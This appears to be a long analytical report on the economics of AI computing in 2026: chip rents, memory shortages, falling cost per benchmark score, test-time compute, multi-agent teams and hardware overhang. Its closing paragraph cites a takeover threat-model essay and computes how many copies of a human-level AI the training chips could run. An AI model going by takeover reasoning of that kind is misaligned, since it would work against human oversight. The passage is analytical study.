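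Two indexes can give very different prices for the same chip. In the last week of November, the B300 cost $7.19 an hour according to the startup Liquid Compute, as reported in The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*, but $10.85 according to EconoTimes. A forecaster who switched between the indexes would see an apparent rise of about 50% or fall of 34% within days. Changes within one index are more reliable than the price level in any of them. On Liquid Compute's index, the B300 was 7% cheaper than at the end of October but 58% more expensive than a year earlier.

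### The memory shortage

Memory became scarce before computing power did, and that shortage is one reason the supply of AI chips could not catch up with demand. SemiAnalysis estimated how much contract prices for two common types of memory chip rose between the first quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. LPDDR5, which is used in phones and thin laptops, rose to about four times its earlier price by this estimate, and DDR5, which is used in desktop computers and servers, rose to about five times.

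DDR5 memory that cost a home computer maker $50 in early 2025 cost about $250 a year later. The maker would have to raise the price of an $800 machine to $1,000 just to cover the difference. Higher memory prices also caused the 33% rise in the price of the Xbox described earlier.

Server makers raised their prices by more than their memory costs had risen, because they feared that memory prices would keep rising. SemiAnalysis reports that some companies then postponed or canceled new data centers because the higher server prices would have reduced their profits. This left fewer chips available to rent, so the memory shortage also raised rental prices.

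Another reason graphics cards for individual users became scarce is that some run AI models well enough for developers to rent them when they can't find or afford a datacenter chip. Rents for the RTX PRO 6000, Nvidia's card for workstations, rose by about 65% in 2026, according to Andreessen Horowitz's figures. Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 highest price in the Yangtze River Delta rises again* reported that servers built from the 5090, Nvidia's card for gamers, sold out in China in September.

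Easing the memory shortage depends on new plants, which take years to build and equip. In the spring, SemiAnalysis also reported a shortage of advanced processors from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes them for Nvidia. SemiAnalysis warned that production problems could worsen all these shortages.

### Who owns the capacity

A few large American companies, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and SpaceX, own most of the world's AI computing capacity. Falling production costs alone would not change this, because these companies can buy more of the cheaper chips than anyone else.

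IT之家's *马斯克再谈 SpaceX 算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商* (2026) reported that SpaceX planned to have 2.5 to 3 gigawatts of computing capacity by the end of 2026 and to add about 10 more in 2027, at a cost of $390 billion. SemiAnalysis estimates that 50 megawatts can power about 24,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. At that rate, 3 gigawatts would power about 1.4 million of them if SpaceX used no other chips.

Companies that use computing power often don't own it. From December 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is due to pay SpaceX $3.1 billion a month for computing, once SpaceX has delivered everything in the contract. Google, which has its own chips and data centers, pays another $920 million a month. Such deals usually run for four or five years and take up a very large part of specialized rental companies' capacity, so smaller customers can rent only what is left. The AI developers often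 help design the data center as well.

Older chips have not passed down to small users the way used computers do. SemiAnalysis found that large AI developers kept renewing contracts for their H100s and H200s, even as they waited for newer chips. In the spring of 2026, half the providers it asked had no group of 64 of these chips to offer.

Governments also decide who gets access to computing power. In November 2026 the United States began requiring permission to ship advanced chips to four Southeast Asian countries, and said it would act against data centers that give Chinese companies remote access to chips those companies are barred from buying. Data centers in Asia that had counted on Chinese customers then looked for American ones, according to the Business Times. Computing became cheaper for Americans in the same weeks that Chinese developers lost access to it.

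### A temporary shortage or lasting scarcity

On one reading, 2026 was an ordinary shortage. Demand jumped, and once supply catches up in a few years, rents will resume the decline they had followed until October 2025. Chips were also scarce in 2023 and early 2024, but the midpoint of one-year H100 contract prices fell by 44% from the first half of 2023 to October 2025. Companies that fear higher prices also order early, which makes a shortage worse. When prices turn, the same companies may try to get rid of what they ordered. At a trading event for computing contracts that NOWnews describes, 59% of the participants wanted to sell and 23% wanted to buy, and some AI companies were trying to pass on capacity they had already agreed to rent.

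On the other reading, computing will stay scarce because better AI makes each chip worth more. A chip's hourly earnings are the number of tasks it completes per hour times the price per task. Suppose better software doubles the number of tasks, and competition lowers the price of each by 30%. The same chip then earns 2 × 0.7 = 1.4 times as much as before, so its rent can rise by 40% while customers pay 30% less per task. *Какая амортизация GPU?* connects this to the Jevons effect, in which using a resource more efficiently leads people to use more of it in total.

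The effect depends on how strongly demand responds. If doubling the tasks per chip cuts the price of a task by more than half, the chip earns less than before. In 2026 demand seems to have been strong enough to prevent this. Shanghai Metals Market attributed the rise in H100 rents in China to demand for inference. One leading application was so short of computing power that free users who reached their limit had to wait a week, and new users could not subscribe.

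The November figures are inconclusive. SpaceX cut its rates for small groups of Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12, but New Street Research thought the company was only bringing small customers closer to what large ones already paid, according to CafeF's *Cơn khát GPU AI có dấu hiệu hạ nhiệt* (2026). Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said that rents were falling for groups of fewer than about 5,000 chips and rising for larger ones. The new American export rules also pushed capacity onto the market for political reasons, which would lower rents for a while whatever the explanation for SpaceX's cut. Many of the people quoted have a stake in the answer. Musk rents out chips, and OpenAI, whose president Greg Brockman considers the world's computing infrastructure severely underbuilt, needs more of it. The investor Michael Burry warned that prices could fall further if the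 reports of large declines were true.

The rent of an old chip is the most useful figure to follow, because the chip doesn't change. If the shortage was temporary, the H100's rent should fall below its October 2025 level of $1.70 once the data centers planned for 2027 are running. If it still rents for $2 or $3 after capacity has multiplied, the work it does must have become more valuable.

Rents have to be interpreted together with the number of chips in use. High rents can reflect either a temporary or a lasting shortage when little capacity has been added, but only a lasting one after a large expansion. Falling rents are clear evidence of oversupply only if chips also sit idle. SemiAnalysis considers the share of chips in use a better signal than hourly market prices because providers rarely change their advertised rates.

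Prices in contracts for later delivery reflect what buyers and sellers expect. SpaceX is reportedly offering 50,000 H200s from early 2027 at about $5 an hour each, 27% below the $6.88 that EconoTimes gave for late November. The lower price seems to reflect an expectation that rents will fall, though customers who rent thousands of chips normally get a discount anyway. A better comparison would use contracts of the same size, one starting now and one in a year.

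Memory prices and chipmakers' margins would help to separate the causes. If memory returns to its 2025 price and Nvidia's selling prices move closer to production costs, but rents stay high, then scarce parts cannot be the explanation, and buyers would be paying for what the models can do. Falling manufacturing costs would then still make computing cheap for people who own a machine, but people who rent might wait much longer.

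## How software brings a capability to cheaper machines

Rents for AI chips rose for most of 2026, yet at the end of July OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, one of its cheaper models, by 80%. According to the programmer Simon Willison, the new price is $0.20 per million tokens (word-pieces) that the model reads and $1.20 per million that it writes. OpenAI said that better low-level software for its chips, partly written by its own models, had reduced the cost of running its models by 20%.

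A 20% saving lowers a $1 price to 80 cents, but Luna's fell to 20 cents. The rest of the cut must have come from other savings or a smaller profit. Latent Space (2026) reports that OpenAI cut the price of Terra, another GPT-5.6 model, by only 20%.

### Where the savings come from

A language model needs about two operations per parameter for each word-piece, so the most direct way to bring an ability to cheaper machines is to get it from a model with fewer parameters. One method is to train a small model on far more text. According to Druva, a data-backup company, GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two word-pieces per parameter, and Meta's Llama 3 8B on about 1,900. The best ratio for a fixed training budget is closer to 20, so Meta used about 95 times as much training computation as that ratio requires for a model of this size. In return, the model needs only 16 billion operations per word-piece,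 compared with 350 billion for GPT-3.

Another method is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to reproduce the output of a large one. Epoch AI warns that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks. It also expects that no training method will give a model below some minimum size strong general abilities to act on its own.

Shorter numbers reduce the cost again, though a developer can hardly repeat the step from 16 bits to 4.

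Dividing a model into experts, as DeepSeek did with DeepSeek-V3, reduces the arithmetic it needs but not the memory. Gundlach and colleagues found that by November 2025 such models were often the best value among open-weight models at moderate and high cost. Models that use all their parameters for every word-piece were the best value only at low accuracy. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the design, because the models with experts also tended to be newer. A data center gains more from this design than a home computer does, because a home computer has to hold all the experts in memory for a single user.

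Finally, sellers compete on price. In the summer of 2026, PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all cut or frozen their prices within six weeks.

### What a fixed score costs

To measure the combined effect, researchers choose a benchmark score and look for the lowest spending that reaches it. METR (2026), an organization that tests AI models, points out that this measure is finite only for models that can reach the score.

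The price per word-piece is not enough to compare what models cost to use, because newer models often generate long chains of reasoning. If an old model costs $10 per million word-pieces and generates 500 to answer a question, the answer costs half a cent. If a new model costs $2 per million but generates 10,000 for the same question, the answer costs two cents, four times as much.

Gundlach and colleagues therefore multiplied the word-pieces each model used on a benchmark by their price. They took the prices from archived pages of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, for April 2024 to November 2025, and always used the cheapest provider. Their benchmarks were GPQA Diamond (doctoral-level science questions), a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition, and SWE-bench Verified (faults in real software that the model has to repair). For each one they fitted this equation:

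log(price of running the benchmark) = a + b × score + c × time

The score is on a logit scale, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%. The coefficient c gives the change in price over time at a fixed score. The main results leave out any model that an earlier one beat on both price and score, since a buyer would have no reason to choose it. The table shows how many times cheaper a given score became each year, with 90% confidence intervals.

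| Benchmark | All models | Open-weight models | Open-weight models, without hardware gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3 (2.4–11.5) | 4.6 (2.2–9.6) | 3.2 |
| AIME | 11.7 (5.3–25.9) | 4.7 (1.9–11.3) | 3.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7 (0.7–32.2) | too few models | too few models |

The software-repair result comes from 13 data points and is consistent with no fall at all.

The open-weight column helps separate the effect of competition on prices from that of technical progress. Any company with enough chips can offer an open-weight model, so the model's price should stay close to the cost of running it. Gundlach and colleagues treat the faster price fall for closed models as a sign of shrinking profits. In the table, adding closed models makes the yearly price fall about 1.2 times as large for science and 2.5 times as large for mathematics, so the estimated effect of competition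 depends heavily on the benchmark.

They then divided the open-weight trend by the improvement in hardware and attributed the remaining threefold yearly gain to algorithms. Algorithms here include everything except hardware and competition, such as better training data and distillation.

Their hardware figure seems to contain a slip. They assume that the cost of a given level of chip performance falls by 30% a year, but the Epoch AI analysis they cite is titled "Performance per dollar improves around 30% each year". If a dollar buys 30% more performance, the cost falls by only 23%. Correcting this raises the algorithmic gain to about 3.5-fold. Using Epoch AI's newer rate of 49% gives 3.1-fold instead, so threefold is a reasonable round number either way.

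The larger uncertainty is which models to count. When Gundlach and colleagues included every open-weight model on GPQA Diamond, the price of a given score fell only 1.2-fold a year, less than hardware alone would explain. They suggest many developers had other goals, such as speed. The threefold gain therefore applies to the models with the lowest price for their score, and a buyer who chooses a typical model may gain much less.

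### Why other estimates differ

In September 2026, Epoch AI published a report by Luke Emberson and David Roodman that found the cost of reaching a given AI benchmark score fell 13-fold a year. According to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, they took the cheapest model that reached each score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games, and counted the tokens (pieces of words) it used. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 answered GPQA Diamond questions for about $0.30 each. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched its accuracy for $0.0004 each, about 725 times less. If Emberson and Roodman used Luna's reduced price, OpenAI's price cut in July accounts for a factor of five in that difference.

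The price of an ability falls fastest when the ability is new. In Epoch AI's data, it fell by 66% a quarter just after a model first reached a given score, and by 32% a quarter two years later. Over a year, the first rate multiplies what a dollar buys by about 75, and the second by about five. Emberson and Roodman suggest, but did not test, that a seller with a new ability can charge extra until competitors catch up. A designer whose product needs an ability that has been on sale for two years should plan for a roughly fivefold gain per dollar each year.

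In *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), Louis Zhu of the Oxford Internet Institute estimated a much slower fall in price. He combined 4,605 benchmark scores into one measure of capability and compared it with list prices from January 2025 to July 2026. The price per word-piece at a given capability fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%, so a dollar bought about 1.7 times as many word-pieces after a year.

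All of that fall came from new models. Suppose a company sells a model for $2, then launches a better one at the same price and never changes either price. Tracking each model separately would show no price change, although $2 now buys more. When Zhu tracked models this way, he found a fall of only 7% a year.

Zhu also tried to calculate the price of a completed task, which is closer to what Gundlach and colleagues measured. He multiplied each model's price by the number of word-pieces it needed for a fixed set of tests. But Artificial Analysis had counted those word-pieces only once, in July or August 2026, so Zhu had to use the same counts for all earlier months. His results are consistent with either a rise or a fall in the price per task, and he withdrew the decline he had reported in an earlier version. The results also don't contradict Epoch AI's 13-fold figure, because his data include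 only 14 of the 87 models behind that figure.

| Study | What it prices | Period | Times cheaper each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | a benchmark run, best deals only | April 2024–November 2025 | 5–10 |
| Epoch AI | reaching a score with the cheapest model | 2023–2026 | 13 |
| Zhu | a word-piece, across listed models | January 2025–July 2026 | 1.7 |
| Zhu | a completed task | April 2025–July 2026 | not established |

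Much of the gap comes from different assumptions about buyers. Epoch AI's figure applies to a buyer who switches whenever a cheaper adequate model appears. Zhu's index gives every listing equal weight, including expensive models that few people use. For 56 models whose usage he knew, the price per word-piece fell about sevenfold in 2025, or 21-fold when he gave popular models more weight. But buyer behavior doesn't explain the whole gap, because in his full data even the cheapest listing above a fixed level of capability became only 1.6 to 2.3 times cheaper each year.

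The measured fall also depends on the period. Half of the fall in Zhu's index happened in two months of 2025, when cheap new models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered his data. He found no fall from January to July 2026. Chip rents were rising in those months, but Zhu did not test whether the two were connected.

All these figures depend on benchmarks, and developers sometimes train models specifically for the tests. Six of the ten benchmarks that anchor Zhu's capability measure showed signs of such training. When he removed them, the ranking of the models hardly changed, but his central estimates dropped to between 29% and 32% a year, and two of the three no longer ruled out a rise in price.

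### Combining hardware and software

Gains in hardware and algorithms multiply. If chips give 1.5 times as much computing per dollar each year and algorithms need a third as much computing for the same result, the cost of an ability falls by a factor of 1.5 × 3 = 4.5 a year. A job that costs $1 million today then gets cheaper as follows:

| Years from now | Cost with both gains | Cost with hardware gains only |
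|---|---|---|
| 1 | $222,000 | $667,000 |
| 2 | $49,000 | $444,000 |
| 3 | $11,000 | $296,000 |
| 4 | $2,400 | $198,000 |
| 5 | $540 | $132,000 |

The cost reaches $1,000 after log(1,000) ÷ log(4.5) = 4.6 years. Better chips alone would take 17 years, and better algorithms alone 6.3 years.

A forecaster has to avoid counting the same gain twice. If the hardware rate already includes chips' higher speed on 4-bit numbers, the algorithmic rate should not include it. Gundlach and colleagues avoid most of this problem by counting as algorithmic progress whatever gain remains after they remove the contribution of hardware.

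The example also assumes that better hardware lowers what buyers pay, which did not happen for renters in 2026. If rents stay level, the cost falls to $1,000 after 6.3 years instead of 4.6. A rent increase like the H100's, from about $1.70 to nearly $3 an hour, would cancel roughly six months of algorithmic progress. At Zhu's rate of 40% a year, which already combines all causes, the same fall would take between 13 and 14 years.

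### What runs on a home computer

Someone who wants to own a system instead of paying for a service needs a model that fits on an affordable machine. In 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models for consumer graphics cards matched the leading models within a year.

According to a copy of the details on Longterm Wiki, one Nvidia RTX 5090, a gaming card that then cost under $2,500, could run models that matched the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch AI considered models with up to 40 billion parameters for this card. Storing 40 billion parameters takes 80 gigabytes at 16 bits each but 20 gigabytes at 4 bits each, so a model that size fits into the card's 32 gigabytes only if its parameters are stored with fewer bits.

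Epoch AI cautioned that developers are more likely to tune small open-weight models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in everyday use may be somewhat longer than the measured lag. A user whose work resembles those benchmarks will notice less of a gap than one who gives the model unusual problems.

Epoch AI had earlier estimated a lag of 5 to 22 months for open-weight models of any size. Gundlach and colleagues estimated a few months to a year in the March 2026 revision of their paper. They also found that the lag depends on the budget. On GPQA Diamond, open-weight models were already the best choice at low and middle prices, and closed models led mainly at the highest accuracy.

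The investor Tomasz Tunguz gave a shorter estimate in the spring of 2026, writing that a model running on a laptop can match a leading model within three to four months, and one running on a phone can do so within about two years. His example is Google's Gemma 4 E4B, which he says matches OpenAI's GPT-4o of 2024 and runs on a phone. But his comparison uses HumanEval, a test of short programming exercises, and a model can equal GPT-4o on that test yet contain much less knowledge.

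The memory shortage has not made these lags longer, because a card bought in 2025 can still hold the same models and can run better small ones as developers publish them. But the shortage has made new machines more expensive. After DDR5 prices rose fivefold, $1,000 worth of memory for a large model cost $5,000. For the cost to return to $1,000, a model with the same ability would have to fit into a fifth of the memory. That would take about 18 months if memory needs fell threefold a year, the rate Gundlach and colleagues estimate for computing needs. This assumption is optimistic, because dividing a model into experts reduces the computing it needs but not the memory.

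### Who gets a new ability first

Cheaper training also changes who can create a model. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of pictures, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, according to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023).

They describe a model's performance as the result of two conversions:

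performance = f_a(f_h(investment))

Here f_h converts dollars into operations and depends on the hardware, while f_a converts operations into performance and depends on the algorithms. When either improves, a given level of performance costs less, so more people can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. Anyone who keeps spending the same amount also gets a better model, which they call the performance effect. Both ideas come from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker et al., 2020), where the scarce resource was training data.

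Suppose a laboratory spends $100 million to train the first model with some ability, and the cost of matching it falls 4.5-fold a year. A company with $1 million can train its own after about three years, and a hobbyist with $1,000 after nearly eight. By the time the company catches up, the laboratory's unchanged budget buys about 100 times as much effective computing as before. The waits would be shorter if training methods improve faster than this example assumes. Epoch AI estimates that the training computing needed for the same capability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, with hardware improving 1.5-fold a year, the company would wait about two years and the hobbyist just over five.

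Large developers have increased their budgets. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* cites an Epoch AI estimate that the cost of training leading models has risen about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. If the laboratory in the example increases its spending at that rate, its lead over the company in effective computing grows more than 40-fold in three years. The laboratory can also keep its best algorithms secret, so smaller developers may not get the full gain in efficiency.

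A large developer's lead matters less where better performance stops being useful. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and a laboratory with a thousand times the budget can hardly improve on that, so small developers can catch up. But in trading or litigation, the user of a slightly better model may win most of the rewards, because they only have to beat an opponent.

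A large developer can also make a capability available sooner by publishing its model's parameters. The hobbyist then skips the $100 million training bill and needs only a machine that can run the model. How soon a capability spreads therefore depends on that developer's decision as well as on prices. Publication also limits what rules based on training computing can achieve, because people can use the model without training it.

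The newest abilities have become more expensive to use, even as older ones have become cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best model on their benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the best models became larger and generated more reasoning text. Scores on GPQA Diamond improved only about half as fast when the researchers held cost constant. If this continues, people with small budgets may lose access to the best models, even though their money buys more each year.

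Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, estimates that leading models cost about 3% as much as a person on the longest tasks at which they succeed half the time. That percentage has not risen as the tasks have grown longer. A company that can tolerate or correct the failures can therefore afford to replace paid work with a new model soon after the model becomes able to do it, even if the model is expensive to run.

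## What kinds of systems plentiful computing makes practical

When computing gets cheaper, designers can build new kinds of systems as well as run the old ones for less. To work out which kind is best for a given amount of computing, Omohundro imagines a perfectly rational designer who chooses the program that best serves the designer's goals on a machine of limited power. The best choice changes as the machine becomes more powerful. The details depend on the task, but Omohundro expects the main stages to come in the same order across tasks.

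### From fixed actions to full rationality

A machine with almost no computing power has to take the same action every time, and that can be enough. In Omohundro's example, the machine moves along a short line with a reward at the left end and a punishment at the right end. If it always moves left, a machine with more computing power can't do better.

With a little more computing, a machine can react to what it senses. Omohundro describes one that moves around a grid and senses only whether each of its two coordinates is negative, zero or positive. The reward is at the center and the punishments are around the edge. A table with nine entries, one for each combination of readings, is enough to steer the machine to the center without any memory of where it has been.

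Learning becomes worthwhile when the designer doesn't know something that matters. Suppose a machine can pull either of two levers, which pay out at different, unknown rates. It should try both for a while and then keep pulling the one that seems to pay better.

A more powerful machine can deliberate, meaning that it builds a model of its surroundings and uses it to predict the results of its actions. In Omohundro's example, the machine will face one of several complicated environments, but its memory is too small to hold the best responses for all of them. It therefore starts with a compact model of each. Once it discovers which environment it is in, it deletes the other models and uses the freed memory to work out detailed responses for that one.

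Omohundro gives no such examples for the remaining stages. A system that reasons about its own reasoning can improve parts of it, for instance by deciding how much thought to give a choice. A self-improving system can model everything it does and redesign itself completely. A fully rational system has enough computing power to calculate the best action every time.

More computing never makes the best design worse, because the machine can leave the surplus unused. But the gains usually shrink as the machine becomes more powerful. Omohundro's rule is that a designer should add computing until the benefit of a little more equals its cost. He uses the same rule to explain why insects persist alongside mammals, arguing that in a simple enough niche, the benefits of a larger brain don't justify the resources it uses. As computing gets cheaper, deliberation becomes worthwhile in more products, though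 a smoke alarm gains nothing from it however cheap the chip is.

### What full rationality would cost

A fully rational system keeps its goals separate from its beliefs. A utility function represents the goals by giving every possible future a number, and the beliefs give each future a probability for every course of action. The system multiplies the two, adds up the results and takes the action with the highest total. If it does this by going through every possibility, the calculation takes about this many steps:

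N × S^N × A^N

Here N is the number of moves it looks ahead, S is the number of different sensations it can receive, and A is the number of actions it can take. With ten sensations and ten actions, each further move multiplies the number of possible futures by 100, and the number of steps by about as much. Looking 10 moves ahead takes 10 × 10^10 × 10^10 = 10^21 steps, and looking 20 moves ahead takes 2 × 10^41.

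If each step takes one operation, an H100 at its peak speed needs 12 days to search 10 moves ahead. The Colossus 2 data center, with about 1.5 million times the computing power, could search 13 moves ahead in about 10 days. Searching 20 moves ahead would take it four trillion years. If computing per dollar keeps growing by 49% a year, a buyer has to wait 11 to 12 years to afford one more move.

Ten sensations is also very few, since a black-and-white image of only 100 dots can take about 10^30 forms. Cheap computing alone therefore can't make a system fully rational at any but the simplest tasks. Designers have to use approximations that skip nearly all possible futures, and the quality of those approximations depends on the software.

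### Hand-coding, learning and search

Moravec had seen part of Omohundro's progression in real programs. At 1 MIPS, the best vision programs were carefully handwritten and could follow a white line. At 100 MIPS, a program could follow a road. It compared camera images with many hypotheses, using so many adjustable parameters that learning programs could set them better than a programmer could.

Programs that read printed text changed in the same way. Good ones appeared at the end of the 1980s, when common computers reached 10 MIPS, and relied on hand-made detectors for parts of letters. Once computers passed 100 MIPS, programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples, and by 1998 the best ones learned everything from examples. Sphinx II, a 1992 speech recognition program, ran on a 15-MIPS workstation with another 100 MIPS of special circuits. It had learned to detect words by training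 on hundreds of hours of recorded speech.

In *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton (2019) describes a pattern found throughout the history of AI. Researchers usually treat the available computing power as fixed, so they improve their programs by building in their own knowledge of the subject. This helps at first. But computing becomes much cheaper in slightly more time than a research project takes, and then a general method that can use the extra power overtakes the programs built on that knowledge.

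Chess is one of Sutton's examples. Many researchers had tried to build human understanding of the game into their programs, and were dismayed when Deep Blue won in 1997 mainly by searching through enormous numbers of moves. The same pattern appeared in Go about 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge about words and the human vocal tract. Sutton concludes that search and learning are the two methods that keep improving as computing power grows. They correspond closely to deliberation and learning in Omohundro's progression.

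A week later, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* that people had only moved their knowledge elsewhere. The networks that label pictures worked well because their designers had built in the idea that an object can appear anywhere in the image. Where designers left something out, the networks failed in ways no person would. One network mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign because it could not reliably identify colors. People also designed each network and assembled its training data. Brooks wanted researchers to account for everything a solution requires, including this human ingenuity.

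He also thought that hardware would stop improving fast enough. Some chip designers told him that the computing power of a single chip would soon take 20 years to double. That has not happened for AI chips, but he was right that training, at least for the leading models, would become too expensive for individuals and university departments.

The evidence on human ingenuity partly supports both Brooks and Sutton. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that human work on algorithms has cut the cost of reaching a given benchmark score more than better chips have, as Brooks would expect. But most of that work has gone into methods that apply to any subject, such as distillation and dividing models into experts, which is the kind of work Sutton recommends.

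### More computation for each answer

A language model can answer immediately or write out its reasoning first. *Think Fast* (2026) tested models that had to answer immediately. The leading models succeeded half the time on problems that take a person a little over three minutes, and the length of problem they can solve at that rate has doubled roughly every year. Adding meaningless tokens to give a model more computation before it answers rarely helped. Extra computation apparently helps only when it produces intermediate results that the model can use.

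In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how much models benefit from longer reasoning. They gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI far larger budgets than usual on five benchmarks, and let each model submit up to 999 answers to a problem. When a model's working text became too long, the model replaced the older part with a summary. The table shows the average gain from raising the budget from the largest in common use to the largest they tested. The last column divides that gain by the number of times the budget doubled.

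| Benchmark | Usual budget, word-pieces | Tested budget, word-pieces | Gain, points | Gain per doubling, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 3.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 1.9 |
| TerminalBench (work on a command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 |
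| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.03 |

TerminalBench gained little in total only because its usual budget was already close to the tested one. The top two rows are averages, and results varied widely between models. The FrontierMath figure comes from just 12 problems. Newer models generally gained more from large budgets. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Opus 4 and GPT-5, stopped improving earlier than their successors.

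These gains are larger than an ordinary user would get, because a problem counted as solved if any of the submitted answers was right. In half of the runs, the model was also told whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts added 25 points with this feedback and 9 points without it. A programmer can often get such feedback by running the program, but someone who asks a medical question usually can't. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports AISI's view that extra computing helps most where agents can verify their own work.

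AISI also found a simple rule for its cybersecurity tests: each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. With such a rule, a designer can calculate where Omohundro's marginal benefit equals the marginal cost. Suppose a solved task is worth $10 and each doubling adds five percentage points:

best spending per attempt = $10 × 0.05 ÷ ln 2 = $0.72

The price of computing does not appear in this formula, so if computing becomes ten times cheaper, the designer should still spend 72 cents. That amount would buy ten times as many word-pieces and raise the success rate by about 17 points. The rule can hold only over a limited range, since no success rate can exceed 100%.

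Longer reasoning stops improving accuracy much sooner on some tasks than on others. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) tested 19 models and found that accuracy on easier mathematics levelled off below 10^16 FLOP per question, an amount that would take an H100 about ten seconds at peak speed. Accuracy on harder problems kept rising for longer as computation increased.

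Accuracy can even fall when a model does more computing. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested two models with 32 billion parameters on 60 competition problems in mathematics, at budgets from 500 to 16,000 word-pieces. Both did best at about 12,000. This doesn't contradict Omohundro's claim that surplus computing is harmless, because his ideal designer would have stopped the models there. In practice, someone has to know where to stop, or the system has to decide for itself. Omohundro places that kind of reasoning about reasoning above deliberation.

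More computing power also does not enable a model to solve problems far beyond its ability. In *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5 solved 83.8% of the easiest puzzles but only 5.7% of the hardest. The models tested failed on the hard puzzles despite writing several times as much text. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and newer models may do better on the same puzzles.

System designers can also use extra computing to run a model several times and combine the results. *InfoOrgBench* (2026) tested this with GPT-5.6 Terra on tasks that involve arranging scattered information into a hierarchy. Combining three runs tripled the cost and changed the average score by half a point or less. Using the correct answer to choose the best of the three added 4.5 points. The model had often produced a better result, but the methods for combining runs could not identify it without the correct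 answer.

### Groups of cooperating agents

Cheap computing also makes it practical to give one job to several agents. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, using the same instructions and tools throughout. Single agents got more rounds of work, so that they could use as much computing as a team.

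The results depended on the task. In financial analysis, a team with a coordinator raised the success rate from 35% to 63%. One agent could read regulatory filings while others searched other sources. In a planning task based on the game Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than a single agent. Agents that worked separately and never checked each other's results did worst, with a success rate of 17%, compared with 57% for a single agent.

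One Minecraft task, making a wall, shows why. A single agent finished in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the materials into place and crafting the wall. A team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. Only the third job was necessary, because looking up the recipe took no time and every agent could already see the inventory. The team used much of its budget on messages.

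Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent on tasks where the single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. On software repair, all four kinds of team did slightly worse than one agent. Those results are less certain than the others because each setup attempted only 20 tasks.

Errors spread most easily when nobody checked the agents' work. By one measure in the study, an estimate of the extra work that failures caused, coordination failures multiplied errors 17-fold in teams of separate agents and about fourfold in teams with a coordinator. The share of tasks that ended in failure rose much less, by a factor of 1.1 to 1.3.

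Kim and colleagues also built a statistical model to predict which design would do best. It correctly predicted the best design for 87% of the setups held back for testing, but explained little more than a third of the variation in performance. A designer can use such a model to choose between a team and a single agent, but not to predict how well either will do.

### How many copies the training chips can run

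A developer that has just finished training a model has enough chips to run a great many copies of it. This is one source of a hardware overhang, which occurs when far more computing power is available than a newly invented AI program needs. The program can run in many copies, or much faster, as soon as it exists.

DeepSeek-V3 shows how large the number can be. Training it on one word-piece took about as much computing as it now needs to write three. DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion word-pieces in about two months, or 5.2 million seconds. If each copy writes 20 word-pieces per second, the same chips can run this many at once:

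3 × 14.8 trillion ÷ (5.2 million × 20) ≈ 430,000 copies

The number of copies a developer can run on the chips used for training does not depend on the model's number of parameters. A larger model trained on the same text in the same time needs proportionally more chips for training, but each copy also needs proportionally more computing power to run.

Memory reduces the number in practice, even though many conversations can share one set of parameters. If each group of 16 chips holds one set, it has about 610 gigabytes left for some 3,300 conversations, or less than 0.2 gigabytes each. This limits how much text a copy can work with. DeepSeek-V3 is also far from able to do most jobs, so these copies are not equivalent to 430,000 workers.

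Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* makes the same kind of calculation for an imagined human-level system in 2036, with figures based on Cotra's model. It assumes that training takes 10^30 FLOP and running one copy takes 10^14 FLOP/s. The computing used for training could therefore run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million copies for a year. The figure for running a copy is deliberately low, a tenth of the central estimate in Cotra's report. The central estimate would give about 30 million copies, still many times the staff of any company.

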